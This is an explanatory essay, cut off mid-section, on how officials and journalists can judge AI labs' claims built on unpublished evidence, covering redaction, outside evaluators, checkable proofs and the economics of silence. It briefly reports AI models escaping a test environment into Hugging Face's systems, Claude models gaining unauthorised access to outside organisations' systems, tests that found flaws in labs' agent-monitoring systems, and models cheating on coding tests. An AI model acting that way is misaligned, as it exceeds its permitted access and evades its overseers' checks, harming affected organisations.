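# How to weigh AI labs' claims that rest on unpublished evidence

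## What labs know that outsiders cannot see

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. They make public claims about what their newest models can do, how dangerous the models might be and how much AI speeds up their own research. Much of the evidence for these claims stays inside the company. It may be a model that nobody else can use, a test that the company ran on its own product, or a document with passages missing. Officials, journalists and funders who have to act on a claim must then decide how far to believe it without seeing that evidence.

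### What staff can see

Most obviously, labs can see their own unreleased models, which they run internally and the public cannot use. Nearly every public model starts out this way, because labs test and adjust a model before they sell access to it. OpenAI finished the main phase of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck's essay *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI had an early form of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, by November 2023 and released o1 in September 2024. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) described another OpenAI model that was good enough for a gold medal at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but still months from release.

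The gap in capability is harder to measure than the gap in months because outsiders cannot run the hidden models. Brinton was able to make a rough estimate in *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026) only because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had published a chart that included both internal and public models. The chart appears in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Brinton calculated that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about five points on the chart's capability index. Outsiders know little about the last internal model in that calculation, which is called "Model 4".

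Staff also see how the company makes its models. A lab's researchers can look at, for example, training code, architecture designs and scaling curves, which plot how performance improves as the developer spends more on training (Cotra, 2026, *Total research transparency would be nice*). Cotra, who works at METR, has spent months trying to get such information from companies. Buck thinks the most important inside knowledge concerns alignment training, the part of training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Lab staff know which problems keep coming up there and how the company patches them. Outsiders know very little about, for instance, how labs train a model's character.

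Companies seldom announce failed experiments, so these are easy to forget, but they can matter as much as successes to someone forecasting progress. For a time many people expected labs to get massive gains by scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards) on long, multi-step tasks. Scaling alone turned out not to be enough, and Buck believes OpenAI's staff knew this well before anyone outside did.

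A lab can also use its internal logs to count how often its engineers use a model, for what work, and how often something goes wrong. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) focuses mainly on what it calls privileged tasks, meaning work that shapes the lab's own research and infrastructure, such as generating training data, evaluating models, and doing safety research. A model with a hidden flaw could do a lot of damage in these tasks, and only the lab can see which of them its models are used for.

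Buck measures the value of inside knowledge by asking how many months into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful as a job at a frontier lab. Buck's median guess is 2.5 months, and the lab employees Buck asked gave similar figures. The advantage is limited partly because employees learn their own company's secrets but have to wait for everyone else's. Companies also wall off projects internally, so a technical employee has perhaps somewhat more than half of the chief executive's informational advantage over an outside researcher. Even the people who built ChatGPT seem to have been astonished by the public reaction to it.

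For most readers, though, 2.5 months is probably too low. Buck is a well-connected researcher who regularly talks to lab staff, and a civil servant with no friends at OpenAI is much further behind. Buck also wrote when competition was pushing labs to release models quickly, and expected the insiders' advantage to grow if one company pulled ahead by using AI to speed up its research. Others expect the same. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view in the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. By December 2026 the gap had become a political question. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed that no lab should use a model to build its successor until the public has had that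 model for at least 90 days.

### The documents, and the people who check them

Outsiders mostly learn about this hidden evidence from documents. A lab usually publishes a system card with a new model, describing how the model was tested and the results. Many of those tests are internal evaluations, which the lab designed, ran and scored itself. A risk report is a lab's written argument about how dangerous its models are. There is often a fuller private version as well as the public one, and some reports go only to regulators.

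Public and private versions of a document differ because of redaction, the removal of information from the published version at the lab's request. Redaction can be slight. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, the copy it received had five passages that the public copy lacked. Redaction can also remove most of the evidence, as a later case will show.

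METR is an outside evaluator, an organisation that is separate from a lab and tests its models or reviews its evidence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR has tested several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's involvement, which is possible once a model is public. To test an unreleased model, an evaluator needs the lab's permission, so the lab has a large say in the terms.

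Outside evaluators have often had poor access to models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators could often only send a model questions and read its outputs, without seeing its internal workings. They got limited information about the model, much of which they could not verify, and had days instead of weeks to work. Two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test this short can easily miss a dangerous ability.

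Access has since improved, at least for METR. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) went further and announced employee-like access, known as embedding, for a METR team. The stated aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the lab understand about the lab's systems.

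### Four kinds of claim

Claims that rest on hidden models or data require different amounts of trust from the reader, so it helps to sort them before arguing about any of them.

- A result anyone can check. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had stood open for more than 150 years, as Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, recounts.
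- A public summary of private data. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.
- A verdict from an evaluator who saw private data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
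- Testimony from staff. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer think the strongest internal models can be safely released.

A mathematician who has never used Claude can check the Riemann proof line by line, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the eightfold figure that way. Outsiders can still ask what the figure measures. It measures code, and more code does not necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic is fairly frank about this. The Decoder quotes its admission that the number "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." But readers cannot tell from the summary whether the count is right, or whether a different count would have been less impressive.

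Some of the statistics that labs publish are summaries of staff testimony. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 of its employees, and their median estimate was that the model Mythos Preview multiplied their output by four. That figure summarizes employees' impressions of their own productivity, so it deserves about as much trust as those impressions. The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself thinks the true number is a bit lower.

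Readers can't consider only the results they can check, because those results tend to answer the easier questions. The Riemann proof leaves no doubt that an unreleased model is extraordinarily good at mathematics, but it provides no evidence about whether Anthropic can keep that model under control. To judge that, an official has to turn to summaries, verdicts and testimony.

### Deferring and being persuaded

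Deference means adopting someone's belief because of their position or knowledge, without having seen their evidence. There is nothing wrong with this, and it is how people know their own date of birth. Persuasion means looking at the evidence and finding that it supports the conclusion, regardless of who presented it. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine learning that the speaker is careless. That would remove the support for a belief held out of deference, but someone who has worked through a proof would still have reason to accept its conclusion.

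Reading an expert report usually means trusting both the experts' honesty and their judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, usefully separates the two. Outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator is not lying about what it found, but the report should, as far as possible, give them enough evidence to judge for themselves what the findings mean. Cotra thinks METR came close to this in its investigation of a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although METR withheld its prompts and code, Cotra writes that a careful reader's interpretation of the report is about as good as her own.

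METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, the source of Brinton's chart, is the opposite case. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Readers therefore have to defer to the experts on a point that the experts themselves found hard to judge. The assessment is still quite valuable, partly because METR disclosed the redactions and described what they covered, but a reader who accepts its conclusions is mostly trusting METR.

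A document can mislead even when every number in it is accurate, if the lab ran a test many times and published only the best runs. Charnock and colleagues list this kind of cherry-picking among the practices that lasting outside access to a model would make harder.

There is a strong case for deferring to labs. Their staff have more evidence, and some of it is decisive. An outsider who judged OpenAI by its public models in the summer of 2024 would have missed o1, and their confident claims about what AI could not yet do would already have been out of date. Anyone who overrules insiders based on public models risks repeating this mistake. It is less clear that inside knowledge changes people's minds about danger. Some lab employees told Buck that learning how their company trains its models had moderately changed their view of the risk, while others said it had made no big difference.

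But the people with the evidence have a stake in what outsiders conclude from it. Cotra points out that lab employees gain much more from fast progress than outside scientists do, though a catastrophe would harm both. The labs also control what outsiders see. When METR sent companies its questionnaire for the Frontier Risk Report, Cotra recalls, lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them, and the companies could then redact what METR wrote. It isn't obvious which way these interests push a lab's claims, since the same lab has reason to make its models sound powerful to investors and safe to regulators. A lab's warning about its own technology may be sincere and also work as advertising.

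Secrecy does not prove bad faith. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that overseers need evaluation results and incident reports from inside the labs, but it accepts that labs have legitimate trade secrets in how they develop and test models. Honest and dishonest labs would both hold back a good deal, so an outsider needs some other way to tell them apart.

A reader can start with the part of a claim that anyone can check today, then ask why the lab is withholding the rest and whether its silence is evidence of anything. Earlier claims that outsiders were eventually able to test provide a track record. The reader can then compare the lab's public report with what is known of the private evidence, and judge the outside evaluators who saw that evidence. Technical proofs can sometimes establish a result without revealing the model, while staff testimony and legally required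 disclosures may bring out things the company would not have volunteered. The reader still has to decide how strongly to believe the claim, usually well short of certainty, and whether that is enough to act on.

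## Finding the parts of a claim that can be checked now

A lab's announcement usually makes several assertions, some much easier to check than others. A reader can separate them by writing each one as its own sentence and asking who could show that it is false. Anyone with the published files and enough expertise can check some of them now. Others become checkable once the lab publishes a proof or opens a model to the public. Only someone with access to the lab's logs, staff or internal models can check the rest.

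Whether readers can check a claim may change over time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced on a call with reporters that an internal model had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up" and give infinite speeds. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not yet published the proof. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on related problems, had already published their own results in a form that a computer could check. On the day of the call, readers could verify their theorems but had to wait for OpenAI to publish its proof before they could check it.

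Published work can still be hard to check. OpenAI also ran an internal model on ten research-level problems set by outside mathematicians and posted its attempts, but conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Most officials and journalists will never check a proof themselves, but they can rely on the fact that hundreds of specialists with no tie to the lab are free to do so and would enjoy finding a mistake.

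### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a kind of logic puzzle in which you are given a formula with *n* variables, each either true or false, and have to find out whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. The obvious method is to try every combination. With 30 variables there are about a billion, and each extra variable doubles the number. The hypothesis, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, was that every method takes exponential time in the worst case.

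The hypothesis is specifically about 3-SAT, the version of the puzzle in which the formula is a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. Under the hypothesis, there is a fixed number *c* above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles. Refuting it requires a subexponential algorithm, meaning one whose exponent divided by *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

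Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both announced on 26 October 2026 that unreleased models had refuted it. The announcements can be divided roughly as follows.

| Assertion | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| The algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle in subexponential time | Anyone who can follow the proof, now |
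| OpenAI's formal proof has no logical gap | Anyone with a computer, now |
| Nobody had published the result before | Anyone who knows the literature, now |
| The model can do equally hard work on other problems | Any user, after release |
| The core idea came from the model, with no human input | Only people with access |
| The search cost a certain amount, after a certain number of failures | Only people with access |
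| The two labs worked independently | Only people with access to both |

People have to check the first assertion through its proof, because running the algorithm would be a poor test. Voss reports that Anthropic's version beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables. OpenAI's is no more practical. The day after the announcement, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien used OpenAI's own parameters to calculate the input size at which its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search, a figure the paper had left out. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he found that the version that achieves the main theorem's speed tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any puzzle that fits in a computer, a test run would look the same whether the theorem was true or false.

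Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A simpler proof from someone else is a particularly good check, because it would still hold if the original had an error in its details.

Szeider's calculation also helps readers judge what the result changes in practice, which they often care about more than the theorem. The 3-SAT algorithms change nothing in practice yet, and outsiders could establish that from the public files. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) assesses the practical effect of an attack that an unreleased Claude model found on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The attack mattered because HAWK was fairly far along toward becoming a standard. But nobody had adopted HAWK as a standard, the attack still takes exponential time, and it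 does not carry over to the related scheme Falcon.

Checking the proof cannot confirm the claims in the bottom rows of the table. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), Anthropic stated that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. It is unclear what counts as human input here. Somebody presumably chose the problem, wrote the instructions and decided how long to let the model run. People may also have done a lot of work afterwards. When an internal OpenAI model settled a famous geometry problem in May 2026, experts stressed that the result would have been less convincing if humans had not cleaned it up, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

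Outsiders can't see a lab's failed attempts, so the lab can cherry-pick problems much as it can cherry-pick test runs. A lab that solves one open problem out of the thousand it tries could publish the same proof as a lab that solves the only one it tries. OpenAI's ten attempted proofs are harder to check but more informative in this respect, because outsiders set the problems and the company ran its model on all of them, so readers know how many it tried.

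### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs in a form that a computer can check step by step. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each line follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Scientific American, reporting on the Navier-Stokes proof, wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness." The kernel applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof, so a Lean proof is the clearest example of a self-certifying result, which anyone can check without access to the model that produced it.

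Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to confirm that this statement, which is written in code, matches the headline claim. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI's refutation. For example, someone could formally state that an algorithm solves 3-SAT in very few steps, but define "step" to allow unlimited work in each one. Lean's kernel would accept a proof of that statement, but the theorem would be worthless. An author could also hide an unproved assumption by adding it as an axiom. This is easy to catch if someone checks the list of axioms that Lean can produce for any theorem.

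Szeider did look at OpenAI's formal statement. It correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the running time than the paper's main theorem. This does little harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a paper proves an exponent of √*n* while the Lean file proves only *n*/log *n*. The second algorithm is much slower, but both exponents grow more slowly than *n*, so either one refutes the hypothesis. But anyone quoting the paper's exact running time has to rely on the ordinary written proof.

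Checking a statement takes much less work than checking a proof. An earlier OpenAI release of mathematical results came with a file that showed where to find each of the twelve main theorems and which axioms it used. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a sceptic had twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The same file listed the review status as "agent-reviewed", and human peer review had not begun. Readers of such a release can rely on the logic immediately, but should wait for a specialist to read the statements before repeating the headline.

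### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

Readers can sometimes check a result directly even if it isn't a theorem. Much of the web's security depends on a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in encryption and digital signatures, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied a "seed" number for each curve and never explained where the seeds came from. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best available explanation, that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke phrase something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Some people suspected that the agency had instead tried huge numbers of seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

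Claude found that the seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. The program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator, tried them as a seed, and moved on if the resulting curve was unsuitable. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, rewrote the procedure independently and ran it. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) shows that the seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, appears as the 1,842nd candidate when the clock reads 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

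This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A 20-byte seed has 2^160 possible values. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 2^26 seconds, and every published seed on Valsorda's list appears within the first 2^13 candidates after its starting time. If the theory were false, a search of that size would have roughly a 1 in 2^121 chance of finding a particular seed by luck. The search finds ten of them, from six starting times. A programmer can repeat the test in an afternoon, so nobody has to trust Anthropic, Claude or even Valsorda about this.

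The suspicion of a backdoor is a separate claim, and checking it takes another step of reasoning. Cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described how the NSA might have rigged a curve if it had 2^70 seeds to choose from. Valsorda calculates that an agency free to pick any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 usable candidates, would have had barely 2^30 choices, or about a billion. That rules out the Bernstein-Lange method and makes other kinds of tampering much less plausible.

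The program generates about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and neither Valsorda nor Anthropic's team has found a good explanation for the difference. Only someone who had rerun the procedure would be likely to notice the discrepancy.

The story of the discovery is much harder to test. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke-phrase theory, and that Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. Checking the seeds can't confirm this account, because they would match just as well if Claude had taken three weeks and needed several hints.

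### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Outsiders find metrics harder to check than proofs or seeds because they often have nothing to rerun. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude had led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. As with the eightfold rise in merged code, outsiders can't recompute the figure, but they can ask what Anthropic counted, who did the rating and what total the percentage is based on.

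Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Each got a rating on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The scale comes from the research group Epoch AI, where Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed a new way to track the automation of AI research. At the "led" level, just below full autonomy, the AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic put none of its work at the top level.

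A count like this depends on written records. A researcher who spends a morning deciding that a line of work is hopeless may leave one short message, while an agent running experiments leaves thousands of lines of logs. If the sample is drawn from those records, the count could overstate the AI's share.

Anthropic had Claude study how people and AI carried out each task, and had a separate Claude model judge the level of automation. This doesn't necessarily inflate the number, since a model could underrate its own role as easily as overrate it. But similar models may well make the same mistakes, so the second is a weak check on the first. It would help to have people rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and to publish how often they agreed with Claude.

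The denominator is the hardest part to interpret. A quarter of tasks, a quarter of working hours and a quarter of the research that matters are different things, so a reader needs to know how much weight each category got. The total also changes as AI improves. Suppose that in February people led 100 tasks and AI led none. By August people still lead the same 100, but AI leads 35 small tasks that nobody would have bothered to do before. AI's share has risen from zero to 26%, although it has taken over no tasks from people. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argued that the "fraction of work done by AIs" is a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes which work a company does. The task list came from July, so a reader would also want to know how Anthropic rated February, when the work may have been quite different.

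The jump from under 1% to 26% may partly depend on where the threshold for "led" was set. More than 90% of the work in August was at the "AI collaboration" level or higher. If a large share of tasks were just below the threshold in the spring, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved many of them above it at once.

It is still reasonable to believe that Claude's role in Anthropic's research grew a lot over those six months. The exact figure deserves much less confidence, and so does any forecast that extends the line from 1% to 26% and beyond. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor these metrics, which would add a verdict from someone outside the company. The public might not see the grounds for that verdict, given that Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment of its research speed. For now, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* puts it, outside knowledge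 of how far AI has automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies." (CSET is a policy research centre at Georgetown University.)

### From the result to the story behind it

A successful check of a published result proves that the result is correct. It also supports the lab's account of how it got the result, though it supports some parts more than others. Readers can judge how much it supports a particular detail by imagining that the detail is false and asking whether the published result would look any different.

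The proofs about the Exponential Time Hypothesis are strong evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI both have extraordinarily capable models. If an AI had not done most of the work, each lab would have needed human specialists who could settle a question that had stood for 27 years and who were willing to let a machine take the credit, which is far-fetched. But the proofs provide hardly any evidence about the claim that there was "no human input", because a researcher's hint on the second day would have left no trace in them.

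The Navier-Stokes result shows that checking a proof can leave questions about how it was produced unanswered. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that Buckmaster and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied it. The company dates the start of its effort to 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The Lean certificate can't settle who deserves credit for the idea, because the theorem is equally true on either account. OpenAI also told reporters that the proof took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, or roughly a century of agent time. That figure matters a great deal for judging what the model could do on a small budget, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for it.

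Sometimes a model's solutions are correct but the lab's description of them is false. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, showed within days that the model had found solutions already in the published literature, as Live in the Future (2026) recounts. Bloom didn't need access to OpenAI because anyone who knew the literature could check whether the problems were previously unsolved. If Weil had claimed only that GPT-5 reached the solutions without looking them up, the claim would have been much harder for Bloom to check.

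Once a lab releases a model to the public, anyone can test a little more of the lab's claim by giving the model hard problems and counting the failures as well as the successes. Repeating the original problem is a weak test, since by then the answer may be in the model's training data or easy to find online. New problems of similar difficulty, chosen by someone outside the lab, would be a much better test.

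## Why evidence is withheld and what silence shows

Once readers have checked what they can, the rest of a claim depends on evidence the lab hasn't published. In October 2026 Anthropic gave two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work. Some information "could be useful to malicious actors", and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons, but a lab with something to hide could conveniently give them too.

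A reader can test a lab's stated reason for withholding evidence by assuming it is the only reason, then working out what the lab would withhold and what it would still publish. If the lab also withholds evidence that this reason doesn't cover, it probably has another reason.

### Reasons for withholding evidence

The table applies this test to five possible reasons. Labs will openly give any of the first four, but hardly ever the fifth.

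| Reason | What should be missing | What the lab could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Helping attackers | Unfixed software flaws, working attack code, biological methods | Types of task, scoring method, results |
| Protecting model weights and defences | Storage and access arrangements, ways past the monitoring | Who tested the defences, for how long, and whether they got through |
| Commercial secrecy | Training methods, amount of compute, architecture, release dates | Safety results and incidents, plus a confidential copy for officials |
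| Legal limits | Users' data, partners' secrets, classified material | The law or contract that applies, and totals that identify nobody |
| Avoiding embarrassment | Bad results on any subject | Everything |

Fear of helping attackers is the easiest reason to accept, because the best evidence of a dangerous ability is often dangerous itself. If a model can talk a novice through growing a pathogen, the transcript that proves it would also teach readers how to do it. But the lab could still describe the test and give the score. In 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes did roughly this for a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their long technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) set out methods and findings on biological and cyber capabilities, and an appendix even included the prompt for an automated grader. Models have become far more capable since then, so evaluators may need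 to withhold more now, but it is still hard to see how a score alone could help anyone make a weapon.

Unlike a biological method, a software flaw is mostly harmless to describe once the program's owner has fixed it and users have installed the fix. A reader can therefore ask a lab when it expects to publish. "Never" would be an odd answer for a software flaw, though it would be reasonable for a pathogen.

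A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards. Labs have to keep quiet about how they guard the weights and monitor their models, but they can still admit that these defences have flaws. METR's *Updates* page lists tests of the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents. Each test lasted three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities, which readers can know about without learning how to exploit them.

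Commercial secrecy is much harder to assess, because almost anything a lab knows could help a rival. Cotra writes that labs find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from publications. Researchers at one company read another's system cards for practical tips on alignment training. Cotra argues that labs should therefore publish more, so that they can copy each other's safety methods, but a lab worried about its lead could see this as a reason to publish less.

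Anthropic gave a version of the commercial reason for its cuts to METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the cuts removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The motive could be profit or safety, because a company that thinks AI is advancing too quickly has reason not to speed up its competitors, and a company that just wants to stay ahead would make the same cuts.

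A British parliamentary committee has since tested this reason more directly. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment, and the company declined on 4 December 2026, again because publication could help other developers. Liam Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee", and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This is a good reply because the committee doesn't train AI models. If Anthropic's only worry is what competitors might learn, a confidential copy should address most of that worry. A second refusal would suggest either that the company has another reason or that it doesn't trust Parliament to keep the assessment confidential.

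Legal limits on what a lab can publish are real but easy to exaggerate. Privacy law may forbid a lab from publishing a user's conversations, and a contract may stop it from describing a partner's systems. But "legal reasons" can also mean that the lab's lawyers would prefer not to admit something that could be used in a lawsuit, which is closer to avoiding embarrassment. A lab that is legally required to stay silent can normally say what the requirement is.

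A lab can usually describe what it removed, even when it can't show it. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed the cuts: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of them had affected METR's conclusions. A list like this lets readers compare the missing material with the stated reason for removing it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it assessed, among other things, whether it agreed with the public justification for each kind of cut. But METR found some of the cuts to its assessment of Anthropic's research speed hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

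If a lab is avoiding embarrassment, the gaps in what it publishes will depend on how bad a result looks, not on its subject. Suppose a lab reports how often its models cheat on a coding test for three releases, then omits the figure for the fourth. Concern about helping attackers or competitors can't explain the change, because the lab has already published the same kind of figure three times. The test may have become too easy to be worth running, but the lab could say so in a sentence.

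Labs do sometimes disclose evidence that makes them look bad. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), so Anthropic could probably have kept those two incidents secret. Anthropic later described the incidents as a failure of operational security in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), where it also admitted to two problems with how its models behaved.

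### Sharing secrets with people you trust

Byrne's request raises the question of why labs don't show their evidence to more people in confidence. Doing so makes a leak more likely, because a secret can get out through anyone who holds it, including people who take security seriously.

METR takes confidentiality very seriously. In February, METR (2026) described a system with six levels of confidentiality and an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", for each unreleased model. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. New staff practise keeping secrets under mock questioning. In August, METR (2026) reported that it had still had two security incidents that year.

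The first began in March, when a METR researcher put an AI-written app on a personal cloud server. The app was supposed to require a login, but a bug silently disabled it, leaving the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app and asked one of the AI agents running there for its API key, the password that a program uses to reach a model. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use enormous amounts of computing, and because the developer had given it the credits for free, so no bill arrived. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive.

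The second incident came closer to a real leak. In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried to log in with stolen passwords and sent staff fake messages. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left open a way to query one of its databases through a public website. A bug there could have exposed unpublished evaluation data, including some outputs from sensitive models that should never have been in that database. METR took the site down while it dealt with the attack, then put it back up a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the bug. The hackers had probed the same part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered it.

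METR believes that nobody stole sensitive data in either case, but it shut nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. It has since hired a head of security and bought more help from outside consultants.

These incidents partly justify a lab's reluctance to share. Suppose each organisation holding a lab's secrets has a 2% chance of leaking them in a given year (an invented figure). If ten organisations hold them and their chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18%. A parliamentary committee would be one more holder, and it probably doesn't use codenames to protect secrets.

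But METR kept its most sensitive category, which includes details of how labs train their models, behind separate barriers, and as far as it knows those barriers held. This seems to suggest that labs should be careful about what they share and where it is stored, rather than share nothing. Readers can also examine evidence at the lab. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's embedded team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic could similarly let Byrne's committee read a printed copy in a room where phones aren't allowed.

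### Why silence can be bad news

Outsiders often can't find out a lab's real reason for withholding evidence. But they can still ask what to conclude from its silence, a simpler question that economists have studied.

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, a seller with private information will reveal it, because buyers will assume the worst about anyone who keeps quiet. Suppose many labs have each given their newest model a safety score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each lab knows its own score and can either publish proof of it, at no cost, or say nothing. It can't publish a false score. Every lab wants outsiders to think its score is as high as possible.

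1. If no lab publishes, outsiders assume that each one has the average score, 50.
2. Every lab above 50 is then better off publishing, so they all do.
3. Only labs between 0 and 50 are still silent, so outsiders now assume that a silent lab has a score of 25.
4. Labs above 25 are now better off publishing too, which brings the average for silent labs down to 12.5.

Each round halves the range. After ten rounds, only labs with scores below 0.1 are still silent. Real labs wouldn't need to go through the rounds, because a lab with a score of 30 can work out in advance what outsiders will think of it if it says nothing.

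Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, outsiders could assume any missing safety result was terrible, and hardly any would be missing.

In practice, people are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had volunteers play a simple version of this game. Senders, who held the information, tended to reveal it when it was favourable and withhold it when it wasn't. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. The senders had a fairly accurate idea of how receivers would react, so they knew that withholding unfavourable information could benefit them.

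A journalist reading system cards gets almost no such feedback, because the true value of a missing result may come out years later or not at all. So where the conditions for unravelling roughly hold, readers should probably be more suspicious of a missing result than they naturally are.

### When publishing is costly

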